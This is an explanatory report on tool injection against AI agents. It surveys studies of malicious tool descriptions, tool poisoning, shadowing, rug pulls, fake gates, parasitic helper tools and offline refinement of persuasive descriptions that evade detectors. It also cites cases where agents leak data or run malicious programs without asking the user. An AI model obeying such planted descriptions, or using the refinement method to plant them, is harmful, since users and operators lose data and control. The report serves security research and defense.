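# Tool injection: how AI agents are persuaded to trust malicious tools, and why filtering instructions does not stop it

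## How an AI agent chooses its tools, and what a tool injection is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. On its own, a language model only produces text. To look up a sales figure, change a file or send an email, it needs a tool, which is a function that the agent calls and other software runs. Each tool comes with a tool description, which consists of a name, some explanatory text, a set of input fields and sometimes a few labels. The tool's maker writes this description, and the agent learns from it what the tool is for.

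In a tool injection, an attacker adds a malicious tool to those an agent can choose from, so that the agent will use it. The attacker doesn't have to break into the agent's computer or steal a password. If the tool's description is persuasive enough, the agent calls the tool and sends whatever information its input fields require. Security researchers have studied the attack since about 2024, and it has become more practical as agents rely more on tools that strangers publish.

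### The agent loop

Suppose a company has an agent with one job. Every Monday it fetches the past week's sales data, writes a report and emails the report to the managers. It has three tools, all of which the company's own programmers wrote: one queries the sales database, one saves documents and one sends email. A run goes like this:

1. The program that hosts the agent sends the model the user's request, together with the descriptions of all three tools.
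2. The model replies with a structured message that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here it picks the database tool and supplies last week's dates.
3. The host program runs the tool's code and collects the result, a table of figures.
4. The host sends the model the whole conversation again, now with the call and its result at the end.
5. The model chooses again. It saves the report, then emails it, and the loop stops when the model answers without asking for another tool.

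Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs look like, and the model decides when and how to call them but never runs anything itself.

Most of what follows depends on step 2. With Anthropic's interface, the tool descriptions go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. A stranger's description therefore sits in the same block as the developer's rules. Anthropic's *Define tools* advises developers to write at least three or four sentences per tool, covering when the model should use it and when it shouldn't, and calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model by default calls a tool when the request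 matches the tool's described capability. The model therefore matches the request against the description even when the description is false.

So tool descriptions influence the model by design, and agents would work badly if they didn't. Honest and dishonest toolmakers both write descriptions meant to get their tool called at the right moment, which is one reason filters have trouble telling honest descriptions from dishonest ones.

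### What the agent sees and what it does not

The agent reads a tool's description before the call and the result after it, but normally does not see the code that runs in between. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude receives only the input format that the developer supplied and the result, never the implementation. Suppose two tools both tidy up a document, but one also copies it to a server abroad. If their descriptions and results match, the agent cannot tell them apart. An agent with access to files could perhaps open the source code of a tool on the same machine, but nothing in the loop makes it do so, and it cannot open the code of a tool on a remote server.

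Whoever runs the tool also controls its result. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) illustrates this with a shopping agent that places a legitimate order through an ordering tool an attacker has tampered with. The goods go to the attacker's address, and the agent receives a false confirmation, which its later steps rely on. *MalTool* (2026) distinguishes a malicious tool's name and description, which get the agent to select it, from its code, which does the harm. It notes that earlier research concentrated on selection and largely neglected the code.

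### Where third-party tools come from

Tool injection poses little risk to a company whose programmers write every tool its agents use. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool use on its platform still involves tools of this kind, which call into the developer's own application. But agents now also get outside tools by several routes.

The main standard by which agents list and call tools on outside servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The host program sends a server one kind of message to list its tools and another to call one. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries. Downloads include automated installations, so the figure indicates how much software depends on MCP but is a poor guide to the number of users.

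The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's tools to change over time. It requires tool names to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search". Host programs must treat the optional labels that describe a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule does not cover the tool's explanatory text, which has more influence on which tool the model chooses. The specification also recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call and that the host should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, but host programs differ in how far they follow these recommendations.

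Users find MCP servers through catalogues. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched an official registry in September 2025, as a preview. Its entries point to code or servers hosted elsewhere, and it ties each server's name to a verified GitHub account or web domain. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the project leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to the marketplaces that build on the registry. An entry is therefore decent evidence of which account published a server, but very weak evidence that the server is safe.

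Skills are another route. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a particular job. Anthropic originated the open format for skills, which is documented on its own site, Agent Skills. At startup the agent reads only each skill's name and description. When a task seems to match, it reads the full instructions and may then run the scripts. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that only a script's output enters the model's context, never its code. As with tools, the model sees a description but not the code that runs. Skills favour the attacker more, though, because the agent is supposed to follow their instructions. Anthropic advises people to use skills only from trusted sources and to treat adding one like installing software.

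Websites may also become a source of tools. *WebMCP*, a draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group that is not an official web standard, describes how a web page can offer tools to a visiting agent, each with a name, a description, an input format and a function to run. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of an article site that publishes a search tool, which calls the same code as the site's search box for human visitors. Google's Chrome team released an early preview on February 10, 2026, according to notes by a W3C Community Group. An agent can encounter a new tool by opening a page, without anyone having installed or approved it. The site also sets the label that marks a tool as read-only, a hint meant to help agents judge when a call is safe.

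### The report formatter

Someone adds a fourth tool to the company's sales agent, a "report formatter". Perhaps an employee connected an outside MCP server because the layouts looked good. The tool's description is a few plain sentences about turning business reports into a clean format for email. The tool does this, but it belongs to an attacker.

This is the simplest form of tool injection. The description only has to make the formatter look like a sensible step between writing the report and sending it, and it contains no orders to the agent or hidden text. The attacker can go further by claiming that reports can't be sent properly without the formatter. Overt commands in a description have also worked, but *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) points out that people and automated defences can detect them, and some attackers now describe their tools in the language of advertising.

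The phrase "tool injection" goes back to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who described "adversarial tool injection" in *From Allies to Adversaries* and built an attack system for it called ToolCommander. Their agents worked with a library of more than 16,000 real interfaces, too many for a model to read all the descriptions at once. A search component called the retriever therefore picks a handful that resemble the user's request, and the model chooses among those. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add tools to an open platform but could not query the model or see the rest of the library. For the attack to succeed, the retriever has to return the planted tool, the model has to call it, and the tool's response has to influence what the model does next.

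The experiments covered requests about YouTube, email and stocks on three small models: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The attack did best against GPT-4o mini on stock queries with a general-purpose retriever, where the planted tool captured the user's request in 91.67% of test queries. In the same setting, the rate for Qwen2 was 38.54%. With a retriever trained on this library, the rate for GPT-4o mini ranged from 42% to 56% across the three topics. The paper also reports success rates of 100% for disrupting other tools and for forcing unneeded calls, but those rates count only runs in which the agent had already called the planted tool.

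Wang and colleagues compared ToolCommander with a rival method that filled the planted tool with text resembling the user's queries. On YouTube requests to Llama 3, the retriever returned the rival's tool more often, 63% of the time against 42%, but the rival captured data in only 11% of queries, against 37% for ToolCommander. They conjecture that the model picks the tool that seems most appropriate to the task, which needn't be the one whose wording is closest to the request. If so, getting a tool retrieved and getting the agent to choose it are separate problems for the attacker.

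The experiment used models from 2024, which newer ones have long surpassed, so its percentages don't show how likely the attack is to succeed today. Wang and colleagues also note that their attack assumes an open platform with little vetting, and that an inspector might well spot the planted tools.

### Prompt injection, tool poisoning and change after approval

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text the agent reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. The attack is indirect when the text is part of the material the agent is working with. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and log entries as places where such instructions can be hidden. In the sales example, a customer might write a message in an order's comment field asking any AI system that reads it for the week's figures. The company's own database tool would return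 the comment along with the numbers. None of the tools in this example is malicious, because the attacker has supplied only data.

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the agent inside a tool description. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs, a company that makes security software for agents, published on April 1, 2025. They demonstrated the attack with a calculator tool that adds two numbers. Its description also contained instructions to read private files, including the keys that give access to other computers, and to pass their contents along in an extra input field. Cursor, a popular AI coding program, followed these instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the stolen key.

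In a second test, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer also connected Cursor to a trusted email server. The calculator's description now contained false rules about the email tool, and the agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this attack shadowing, and it doesn't require the agent to call the calculator.

A tool injection fails if the agent ignores the planted tool, but a poisoned description can work even if the agent never calls the tool it belongs to. In the 50 tool poisoning tests in *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026), the poisoned tool never runs, and the damage comes from a legitimate tool that the agent calls with the attacker's arguments. The formatter's maker could combine the two attacks by hiding instructions in its description, but a defender who looks only for hidden instructions will miss a version of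 the formatter that has none.

An operator can change a tool after users have approved it, which Invariant Labs and many others call a rug pull. In an example on Simon Willison's weblog, a user approves a safe-looking tool on the first day, and by the seventh it is sending the user's access keys to an attacker. The sales agent's formatter might be rightly approved in the first week and behave perfectly for a month before it begins to copy reports or its operator adds hidden instructions to its description.

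Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *MCPXKIT* (2025) uses "direct tool injection" for malicious instructions inside a tool's description, which this report calls tool poisoning. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines "tool stream injection" more broadly still. The attacker's content is in tool definitions in 537 of its 959 test cases, and in return values or error messages in the other 422, where the attack resembles prompt injection. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) separates attacks whose content arrives when the agent lists its tools, before any task has begun, from those whose content arrives while the agent is working.

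*MCP-ITP* (2026), which treats tool poisoning as a special form of indirect prompt injection, reports that methods designed for planting instructions in tool results lose most of their success when an attacker moves the same instructions into tool descriptions. A success rate for "tool injection" therefore means little unless the reader knows where the attacker put the text.

### What the attacker stands to gain

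With the formatter in place, the attacker has three possible gains.

The smallest is the call itself. Once the agent calls the formatter, the attacker's code runs, and whatever it returns goes into the agent's context, where it can influence the agent's next choice. The call can also be worth money. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who steers agents towards a favoured product, partly by having the planted tool falsely report that competing tools are not working.

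The attacker also receives whatever data the agent passes to the tool. A formatter needs the report's contents, so the agent sends the week's sales figures as an ordinary argument, and the call looks normal. Because the attacker designs the input fields, they can add others that would seem reasonable, such as one for the recipients' addresses or one for the underlying data "for the charts". The agent may simply fill them in.

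The formatter can also alter the report, for example by changing a total or a supplier's bank details. The agent then emails this version to the managers from the company's own address. The managers have reason to trust it because it comes from the system that writes to them every Monday. The agent may not notice the change unless it compares the returned text with what it sent.

Studies count these gains differently. An attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the attack reached its goal, and each study sets its own goal. In one ToolCommander setting, Llama 3 called the planted tool on 89% of stock queries, but the attempt to disrupt the legitimate tools then succeeded only 7% of the time. The same attack could therefore be rated a success or a failure, depending on whether a study counts calls to the planted tool or disrupted tasks.

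## How a malicious tool comes to look like a required step

The sales agent already has all the tools it needs for the Monday report, so it has no obvious reason to use the attacker's formatter. The attacker has to create a reason, and can do so by making the formatter look necessary.

Apparent necessity is an agent's false belief that it needs a given tool to do its task properly. "Belief" is shorthand for a behavior researchers observe, in which the agent calls a tool when the tool's description contains a certain claim and does not call it when the claim is missing.

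### Relevance, preference and necessity

A tool is relevant when it fits the task, as a report formatter does for a job that involves reports. Relevance alone may not be enough to get the tool called, because an agent that can finish the job without it has no reason to call it.

When several tools could do the same step, their descriptions can influence which one the agent picks. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), which analysed 10,831 MCP servers, reports that agents were up to 260% more likely to select a server over equivalent rivals when its descriptions met the study's quality standard. Attackers can use descriptions this way too. In *Les Dissonances*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues tested an ordinary web search tool against a malicious one whose description advertised its speed. An agent running on the model Qwen2.5 chose the malicious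 tool for all 30 test queries.

If an attacker makes an agent prefer a malicious tool, that tool replaces a legitimate one in a step the agent had already planned. If the attacker makes the malicious tool look required, the agent adds a step for it. All the legitimate tools still run and the task still gets done, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

### Four ways to make a step look required

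Attackers in the published experiments mostly use four framings, each of which imitates something an agent meets in honest work.

- Prerequisite of another tool. The attacker claims that a tool the agent is about to use needs something the planted tool provides, for example that the email system handles only formatted reports. Agents deal with real dependencies all the time, and ignoring one usually makes the next call fail.
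- Validation or security check. The formatter might offer to check the report for errors before it goes out. A check seems cheap and harmless, it rarely conflicts with what the user asked for, and skipping it could spoil the result.
- Standard workflow step. The attacker presents the formatter as something the company always uses between writing and sending. The agent usually has no independent knowledge of the company's habits, so the description may be its only information on the subject.
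- Gate. Text in the agent's path tells it that it must accept some terms or confirm something before it can continue. If the agent takes this at face value, going through the gate is the only way to finish.

Developers train and grade agents largely on whether they finish tasks. An unnecessary tool call takes a few seconds, while a missing step can make the whole task fail, so it makes sense for an agent to call a tool when in doubt. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments below do not test it directly, because none of them compares agents that differ only in how strongly their training rewarded finishing tasks.

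*The Long Con on the Web* (2026), a study of fraud against coding agents, offers some indirect support. It concludes that models can mistake passing a verification for permission to act. One model, GLM-5.1, did extra checks of its own and more often rejected suspicious actions despite the pressure to complete the task. The study describes a trade-off between efficient execution and vigilance, and notes that newer and more capable models are not necessarily more resistant.

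Attackers can support any of these framings with smaller devices. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, a toolkit that turns ordinary agent tests into prompt injection tests, list the ones they saw in successful attacks. An attacker may present a false value as:

- a correction to an outdated record
- a requirement of the platform
- a preference the user has saved
- an ordinary field in the surrounding data.

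Other malicious tools impersonate the user or someone the user trusts, or present an extra action as a safety or clean-up measure. These examples come from selected cases, so they don't show how common each tactic is.

In one of those cases, a simulated customer ordered food to a hospital. A merchant's product name contained a false notice that the delivery address had changed, and the agent sent the order to the attacker's address. When the customer questioned this, the agent defended the new address as a verified platform record. The agent went wrong because it believed a false claim about what a correct delivery required, not because it meant to disobey its user.

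### Framing a tool as a mandatory step

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of getting a malicious tool into an agent's workflow. WebMCP is a draft specification that lets a web page offer tools to a visiting agent. The attacker controls a third-party script on the site, such as an advertising component, and uses it to add or replace tools.

The experiments covered four tasks and three models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task closely resembles the sales agent's, with the agent fetching weekly sales data, writing a report and emailing it to management. The others were saving an article to a knowledge base, checking out of an online shop and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker's server. The averages across all three models and four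 tasks were:

| What the attacker did | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Took a legitimate tool's name before the session began | 100% | 17% |
| Swapped a legitimate tool for a malicious one during the session | 94% | 18% |
| Described an extra tool as a mandatory workflow step | 59% | 81% |
| Gave an extra tool a plausible business name | 39% | 83% |
| Buried the mandatory-step claim in a long text about compliance | 36% | 85% |
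| Marked an extra tool as required by policy | 17% | 65% |
| Described an extra tool as a prerequisite | 13% | 82% |
| Labelled an extra tool read-only | 6% | 83% |
| Gave an extra tool a neutral name and description | 0% | 81% |

The neutral tool was described only as a way to process and reformat data, much like the simplest version of the sales agent's formatter, and no model ever called it. When the agent's other tools were already enough for the task, relevance alone did not get the tool called, and the attacker had to give the agent another reason to call it.

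When the tool was described as a mandatory step, agents called it in 59% of runs. They completed 81% of tasks in those runs, the same share as with the neutral tool, so the attack did not visibly harm the work. Replacing a legitimate tool succeeded far more often but usually stopped the task at its first step. Lee and colleagues attribute this to their own design, because the malicious replacements did not return the results the agent needed to continue. A more careful attacker could return them and would probably break fewer tasks. In a later test, Lee and colleagues blocked replacement by binding each tool's name to the website that registered it, a form of provenance.

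The 59% result came from a description that combined a claim of necessity with a direct instruction to call the tool before a legitimate step. A calmer claim that another tool needed specially prepared input succeeded in only 13% of runs. Claiming a dependency therefore seems much less effective without an order to call the tool, at least when the attacker has not refined the wording through repeated trials.

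The paper also describes two of its tests inconsistently. It presents the 13% test both as a prerequisite claim and as framing through the tool's title. The test that scored 39% used a report formatter. According to one passage, the tool's description included a warning that reports might display badly without formatting, but another passage attributes the whole effect to the tool's name, so readers can't tell how much the warning contributed. Either way, 39% is probably a better guide than 59% to a formatter whose maker gives the agent no orders.

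The mandatory-step description worked on GPT-5.4 in 78% of runs, on Gemini in 62% and on Claude Opus 4.6 in 38%. When Lee and colleagues buried the claim in about 1,200 words full of references to compliance standards, Gemini's rate rose to 72%, but Claude ignored the tool in all 40 runs. They suggest that the padding may have deterred Claude. Newer models were not always more resistant. With the mandatory-step description, the rate fell from 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% for Opus 4.6, but rose slightly from 72% for GPT-4o to 78% for GPT-5.4.

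The mandatory-step attack also worked better the earlier the tool appeared. It succeeded in 82% of runs when the tool appeared before any sensitive data had entered the conversation, in 62% when it appeared after that but before the final action, and in 28% when it appeared immediately before the final action. These figures come from a separate test, so they are best compared with one another, not with the 59%. Perhaps an agent that is one call away from finishing has less need for a new step. For the sales agent, a formatter present from the start of the Monday run is more dangerous than one that appears just as the agent is about to send the email.

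Lee and colleagues tested the attacks on software that imitates WebMCP, not on Chrome's own version, and used only four tasks. They also did not check whether real users would notice the extra step. The ranking of the attacks is more informative than any single percentage.

### The read-only label

WebMCP and MCP both let a toolmaker label a tool as read-only, meaning that calling it changes nothing. Lee and colleagues tested the label twice and got contradictory results. In the tests above, a tool with the label succeeded in 6% of runs. In a second experiment, which varied one part of the tool's definition at a time, a tool with the label and no persuasive description succeeded in 87% of runs.

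The experiments differed in more than the label. The 6% is an average over four tasks, and the paper's example is a "report auditor". The 87% comes from one fixed task with a tool named "audit logger", which by itself suggests a step that a company might require. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this name can produce substantial success even with a neutral description. The 0% baseline in the second experiment used a different name, "diagnostic probe", so the jump from 0% to 87% reflects both the name and the label.

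The name probably doesn't explain everything. The same experiment also tested the audit logger with extra text in its input fields but no label or persuasive description. GPT-5.4 never called that version but called the labelled one in 60% of runs, so the label does seem to have influenced it. The comparison is less useful for Claude. The labelled tool succeeded every time and the one with extra input text never did, but adding the extra text to a tool with a persuasive description also cut Claude's rate from 100% to 0%, so the text itself may make Claude less likely to call the tool. Every model's score in this experiment is a multiple of 20%, which would fit as few as five runs each.

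Most likely, the label can reinforce a name that already sounds like a required step, but does little without such a name. Agents also can't solve the problem by distrusting tools that lack the label. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools on randomly sampled servers had no such labels.

### Helpers that attach themselves to popular tools

An attacker can exploit the awkward requirements that many legitimate tools already have. Li and colleagues looked at tools for LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular frameworks for building agents. One LangChain tool finds financial news about a company but requires its stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple, instead of its name. The researchers added a helper tool described as converting company names into tickers, and the agent called it just before the news tool.

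The agent did not need the helper, since its underlying model, GPT-4o mini, supplied the tickers itself and used the news tool correctly when no helper was available. Li and colleagues attribute the agent's use of the helper to a tendency to favour outside information over the model's own knowledge, which may be out of date. That tendency is generally sensible, but here it let the attacker insert a tool into the workflow.

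Other tools need airport codes or a list in a particular format, and an attacker can exploit any such requirement. A helper described as validating JSON, a common data format, can seem relevant to any tool that takes JSON as input. In one test, an agent called such a helper before a tool that runs system commands, whether or not the helper actually validated anything. Helpers can also come after a tool. In a ride-booking test, a planted tool was described as adding tax and tips to a fare, and GPT-4o placed it directly after the legitimate fare tool in each of ten rounds.

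Li and colleagues built an automatic scanner called Chord to find out how many real tools are open to this. For each legitimate tool, Chord generates one malicious helper to run before it and another to run after it, then has an agent attempt five suitable tasks with each helper. If the agent calls a helper, Chord tests whether that helper can collect data and whether it can alter the results. Of 281 tools, the researchers tested the 66 they could set up without payment or elaborate preparation.

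Li and colleagues were able to attach helpers to 50 of the 66 tools, collect data in connection with 48 and alter the data of 45. These are legitimate tools that an attacker could exploit, not malicious ones. The threshold was low, since one success in five rounds was enough, but attacks on the vulnerable tools often succeeded much more regularly. The median success rate for getting a helper called before a vulnerable tool was 100% in both frameworks. For helpers called afterwards, it was 60% in LangChain and 80% in Llama-Index.

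Li and colleagues give an example of a data-collecting tool that offers to check a location before the agent searches for the nearest airport. It asks for the location the user typed and the user's current address, supposedly to catch mismatches. The tool received the address whenever the agent had it in its context. Chord found that helpers could also collect other data, including medical search queries, document contents and financial reports.

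In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the data seem necessary as well as the tool. Their attack presents the planted tool as a default part of the agent's workflow, then presents the user's request, the conversation history or the list of installed tools as information the tool needs to work correctly. A formatter, for example, could request the full conversation, supposedly to match the report's tone.

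Helpers can also alter data. In one demonstration, a tool presented as a stock data validator raised the prices by 10% before passing them on. In another run, a planted helper replaced Netflix's ticker with Nike's, so the legitimate tool looked up the wrong company. An agent that trades shares could then place the wrong order even though every legitimate tool had worked as designed.

Li and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning can make an agent more vulnerable, because the attack depends on the agent understanding how the helper relates to the other tool. Helpers placed before a tool succeeded in 75.2% of attempts on GPT-4o, 57.9% on GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9% on the smaller Llama 4 Scout, which often called tools in the wrong order or made invalid calls. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, since Li and colleagues generated the helpers with GPT-4o and reused them on the other two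 models. The attack may also fail on a weak model only because the model is bad at using tools.

### Fake gates and routine security checks

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested web-browsing agents on existing replicas of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They planted persuasive text where an outsider could plausibly write it, such as a post or the location field of a calendar event. One text claimed that the agent had to accept terms and conditions before it could view the event. An attack succeeded when the agent clicked the planted button or link, which led to a site the attacker controlled. This is prompt injection, with no malicious tool involved, but the agent faces the same false claim that it can't finish without an extra step.

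The test ran each of six models on 630 combinations of task and planted text. Attacks succeeded in about 25% of the runs, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Only some of the texts were gates, so the success rate for gates alone may differ. The calendar example belongs to a group of texts that appealed to authority, which accounts for 130 of the 948 successes. The design gives that group 540 attempts, so about 24% succeeded, close to the overall rate.

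In a small follow-up test, Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the wording so that the planted text named what the user wanted, such as the details of the event. The attack's average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar site and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food delivery site. They warn that the sample is too small to generalise from, but the increase makes sense, because a planted step is more convincing when the agent's specific goal appears to depend on it.

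Whether the gate was a button or a link also mattered. In a controlled comparison on one email task, buttons succeeded 46% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and links 6%, and the gap was similarly wide for the two other models tested. Buttons may work better because real websites use them to ask visitors to continue, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

In *Friendly Fire*, published by the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, on July 8, 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov have a coding agent test a third-party software library for security problems. The library's documentation presents a malicious program as part of the project's routine security checks. The agent concludes that the program is necessary for the review and runs it without asking the user.

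The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both products were in a mode that lets an automated check approve commands it classifies as safe. Khlaaf and Milanov set out to show that the attack is possible, and their work does not show how often it would succeed.

The paper compares this attack with a real incident in which the maintainer of jqwik, a software testing tool, planted an instruction for AI agents to delete tests and code. Claude Code detected and stopped it, but some other agents did not. Deleting code obviously conflicts with what most users want, whereas running a security check fits a security review, so sticking to the task doesn't protect the agent and may even make it more likely to run the malicious program.

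In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI, who was not one of the report's authors, said that more advanced models sometimes noticed inconsistencies in the exploit and ran it anyway.

### When the tool really is a prerequisite

Suppose the company's security team requires a confidentiality stamp on every outgoing report and sets up the email system to reject reports without one. The team gives the sales agent a stamping tool and writes in the tool's description that the agent must call it before sending. This tool really is required, because the agent could not send reports without it.

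An honest tool's description could be almost identical to the malicious formatter's. Emphatic wording doesn't distinguish the two, since Li and colleagues found that descriptions of popular honest tools also use words like "always" and "must". Many real tasks require steps in a fixed order. In the graphics driver task, for example, the agent has to download the driver before it can run the installer. A rule against believing any claim that one tool must be called before another would break a large share of useful agents.

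Developers can tell the stamping tool from the formatter by skipping each step in a test environment, with a harmless recipient. The email system will reject an unstamped report but accept an unformatted one. This test fails when skipping a required step causes no immediate error. For example, a missing record that the company must keep for auditors might go unnoticed for a year. The test can also mislead if the attacker controls another tool in the chain and makes it return a false error whenever the agent skips the formatter.

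Another way is to ask whether the person making the claim is entitled to make it. Wang, Xiang and colleagues use this rule to decide which of their test cases count as attacks. A job candidate can describe their qualifications in a CV, but has no authority to tell the recruiter's agent to hire them or to announce that HR has approved the hire. The researchers meant the rule for text planted in documents and messages, but it also works well for tool descriptions. The formatter's maker can reliably describe what the formatter does, but the security team, not the maker, has authority over what the company's email system accepts and what its policies demand. To apply the rule, the agent or its host program must know who wrote each description.

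This rule does not catch the ticker helper. Its maker offers only to convert names into tickers, which is within the maker's authority, and the requirement for a ticker comes from the legitimate news tool. The agent does need a ticker, but it wrongly assumes that it needs this helper to get one, when the model could have supplied the ticker itself. For helpers of this kind, the useful test is whether the agent can do the task without them.

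A tool can be malicious even when the step it performs is truly required. The email system might require a stamp on every report, and the stamping tool might apply it correctly while its operator keeps a copy of each one. The requirement is a reason for the agent to find some tool that stamps reports, but it isn't evidence that this particular tool is safe to trust with them.

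## What repeated persuasion attempts add

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a calm claim that another tool needed specially prepared input persuaded the agent in only 13% of runs. An attacker with such a low success rate can reword the claim and try again.

The formatter's maker can do this in two ways. Before publishing the tool, the maker can test different wordings on a private agent until one works. This offline refinement produces a better description. After publishing the tool, the maker can keep trying to get through to the company's own agent. These live attempts give an attack more chances, whether or not the attack improves. Academic studies of malicious tools mostly measure offline refinement, while the figures that AI companies publish mostly cover live attempts at prompt injection.

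### Refining a description before anyone sees it

The attacker starts with a stand-in agent, which can be any model that uses tools, and gives it a list of tools that includes the malicious one. A second model drafts several descriptions of that tool. The attacker sends the stand-in some ordinary requests, records which tool it chooses, and has the second model revise the drafts in light of the results. Each draft's score is a simple fraction:

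score = requests for which the stand-in chose the malicious tool ÷ requests sent

The loop repeats until the score is high enough or stops improving.

The attacker can do all of this without contacting the victim. Public catalogues supply examples of honest tool descriptions, and the attacker can invent plausible requests, since many companies probably ask for a weekly sales report in much the same words. The attacker needs to see only the stand-in's choices, so the method works even with models whose inner workings are secret. But the victim's agent may run on a different model, and a description that persuades the stand-in may not persuade that model.

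### How well refined descriptions carry over to other models

Three researchers at the University of Utah tested this in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, published in October 2026. For each legitimate tool, they wrote a description of a malicious rival that claimed to do the same job, and refined it against Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The agent then saw ten or twenty tools, including both of these. An attack succeeded when the agent selected the malicious tool instead of the legitimate one. The researchers wrote no harmful code, so their figures don't measure damage.

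The tools came from three collections. MetaTool has 199 tools, mostly OpenAI plugins. MCP-Atlas has 220 tools from 36 real MCP servers, and its tasks take three to six tool calls. The researchers built TSABench from 144 tools on the official list of MCP servers. Its final test used requests left out of the refinement.

With ten tools to choose from, the agent chose the malicious one in 88.65% of tests on TSABench and 87.94% on MetaTool. With twenty, the rate was 80.14% on both. On tasks that needed several tools, it was 82.5% on MetaTool and 80.1% on MCP-Atlas. The paper's overall average, 83.23%, is almost exactly the mean of these six figures. All six come from agents running Llama 3.3, which is also the attacker's stand-in model, so the average covers only the case where the two models match.

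The rates fell only slightly on models that the researchers had not used for refinement, averaging 81.91% across four such models. They ranged from 74.46%, for an older Qwen coding model on MetaTool, to 92.13%, for GPT-5 on TSABench.

The baseline for these rates is how often an agent would pick a malicious copy with no special wording, not zero. If the agent has to choose between two tools for the same job, that should be about half the time, or probably a little less because agents sometimes pick an unrelated tool. Without any attack, Llama 3.3 chose the right tool in 82% of TSABench tests, so it might pick such a copy in about 40% of them.

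The researchers also ran four earlier attacks, including a refinement method from *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The table gives average success over TSABench and MetaTool, with ten tools available.

| How the attacker wrote the description | Same model as the stand-in | Four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the legitimate one and added a tag to draw attention | 46% | 48% |
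| Reworded it by fixed rules in an advertising style | 44% | 39% |
| Refined it with Attractive Metadata Attack | 63% | 65% |
| Refined an explicit order to choose the tool | 79% | 68% |
| Refined it with the Utah method | 88% | 82% |

The tag and the fixed advertising rules did about as well as a coin toss. The paper reports 51.06% as the best result for the advertising rules, but its appendix contains a higher one, 56.02% on GPT-5 with twenty tools.

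Repetition alone doesn't achieve much either. A basic version of the Utah loop, without the researchers' added guidance, succeeded in 40% of tests. The paper's descriptions of this version conflict. According to the main text, it used feedback on the stand-in's choices, but according to the appendix, it worked from a single request and reworded the description whatever the stand-in chose. Guidance based on how earlier drafts had performed, together with testing on more varied requests, raised the success rate from 40% to 89%.

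The agent still chose the malicious tool in 75.88% of tests when three legitimate tools could also do the job. With three malicious tools and one legitimate tool, it chose a malicious one in 95.03% of tests. One MCP server can offer many tools, so planting three takes an attacker little more effort than planting one.

Five automated detectors, which mostly look for commands or signs of malicious intent, rarely flagged the refined descriptions. The highest detection rate was 4.25% on TSABench and 6.36% on MetaTool. These percentages would fit a sample of 47 descriptions, with the best detector catching two on TSABench and three on MetaTool.

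The researchers also asked 20 people recruited online to rank sets of six descriptions, one honest and five malicious, from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The honest descriptions averaged 4.03 and the refined ones 4.00, while the two kinds with overt tags or orders averaged 2.57 and 2.68. Descriptions written with the fixed advertising rules averaged 3.90, so people seem to overlook any malicious description that reads naturally, refined or not. The study was small, though, and can't rule out a difference between the honest and refined descriptions.

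In these experiments, a legitimate tool for the job was always available, and the agent was instructed to choose only one tool. The experiments therefore measure which tool the agent prefers, not whether a tool seems necessary. They don't show how much refinement would help the formatter, which has no competing tool. The results apply more directly if the attacker imitates the company's email tool.

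For ethical reasons, the researchers did not attack real users. They published a harmless version of their server on a public MCP platform and simulated a user with the coding agent Cline, which chose their tool every time. This shows that the attack is feasible, but not how often it would work in practice.

### Getting called and getting control

Other studies of refinement define success differently. Mo and colleagues tested four models on ten simulated jobs, such as portfolio management and IT operations, and counted an attack as successful when the agent called the planted tool. When the attacker knew the agent's line of work and its tools, the rate ranged from 81.43% for GPT-4o mini to 95.58% for Gemma 3 27B. When the attacker knew neither, it ranged from 23.10% to 83.10%.

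They also measured how much personal data the agents leaked. Each agent held an invented user's details, which its instructions marked as confidential. When the attacker knew the agent's line of work, the score for leaked data was within two percentage points of the call rate for every model, so agents that called the tool filled in nearly all the requested details.

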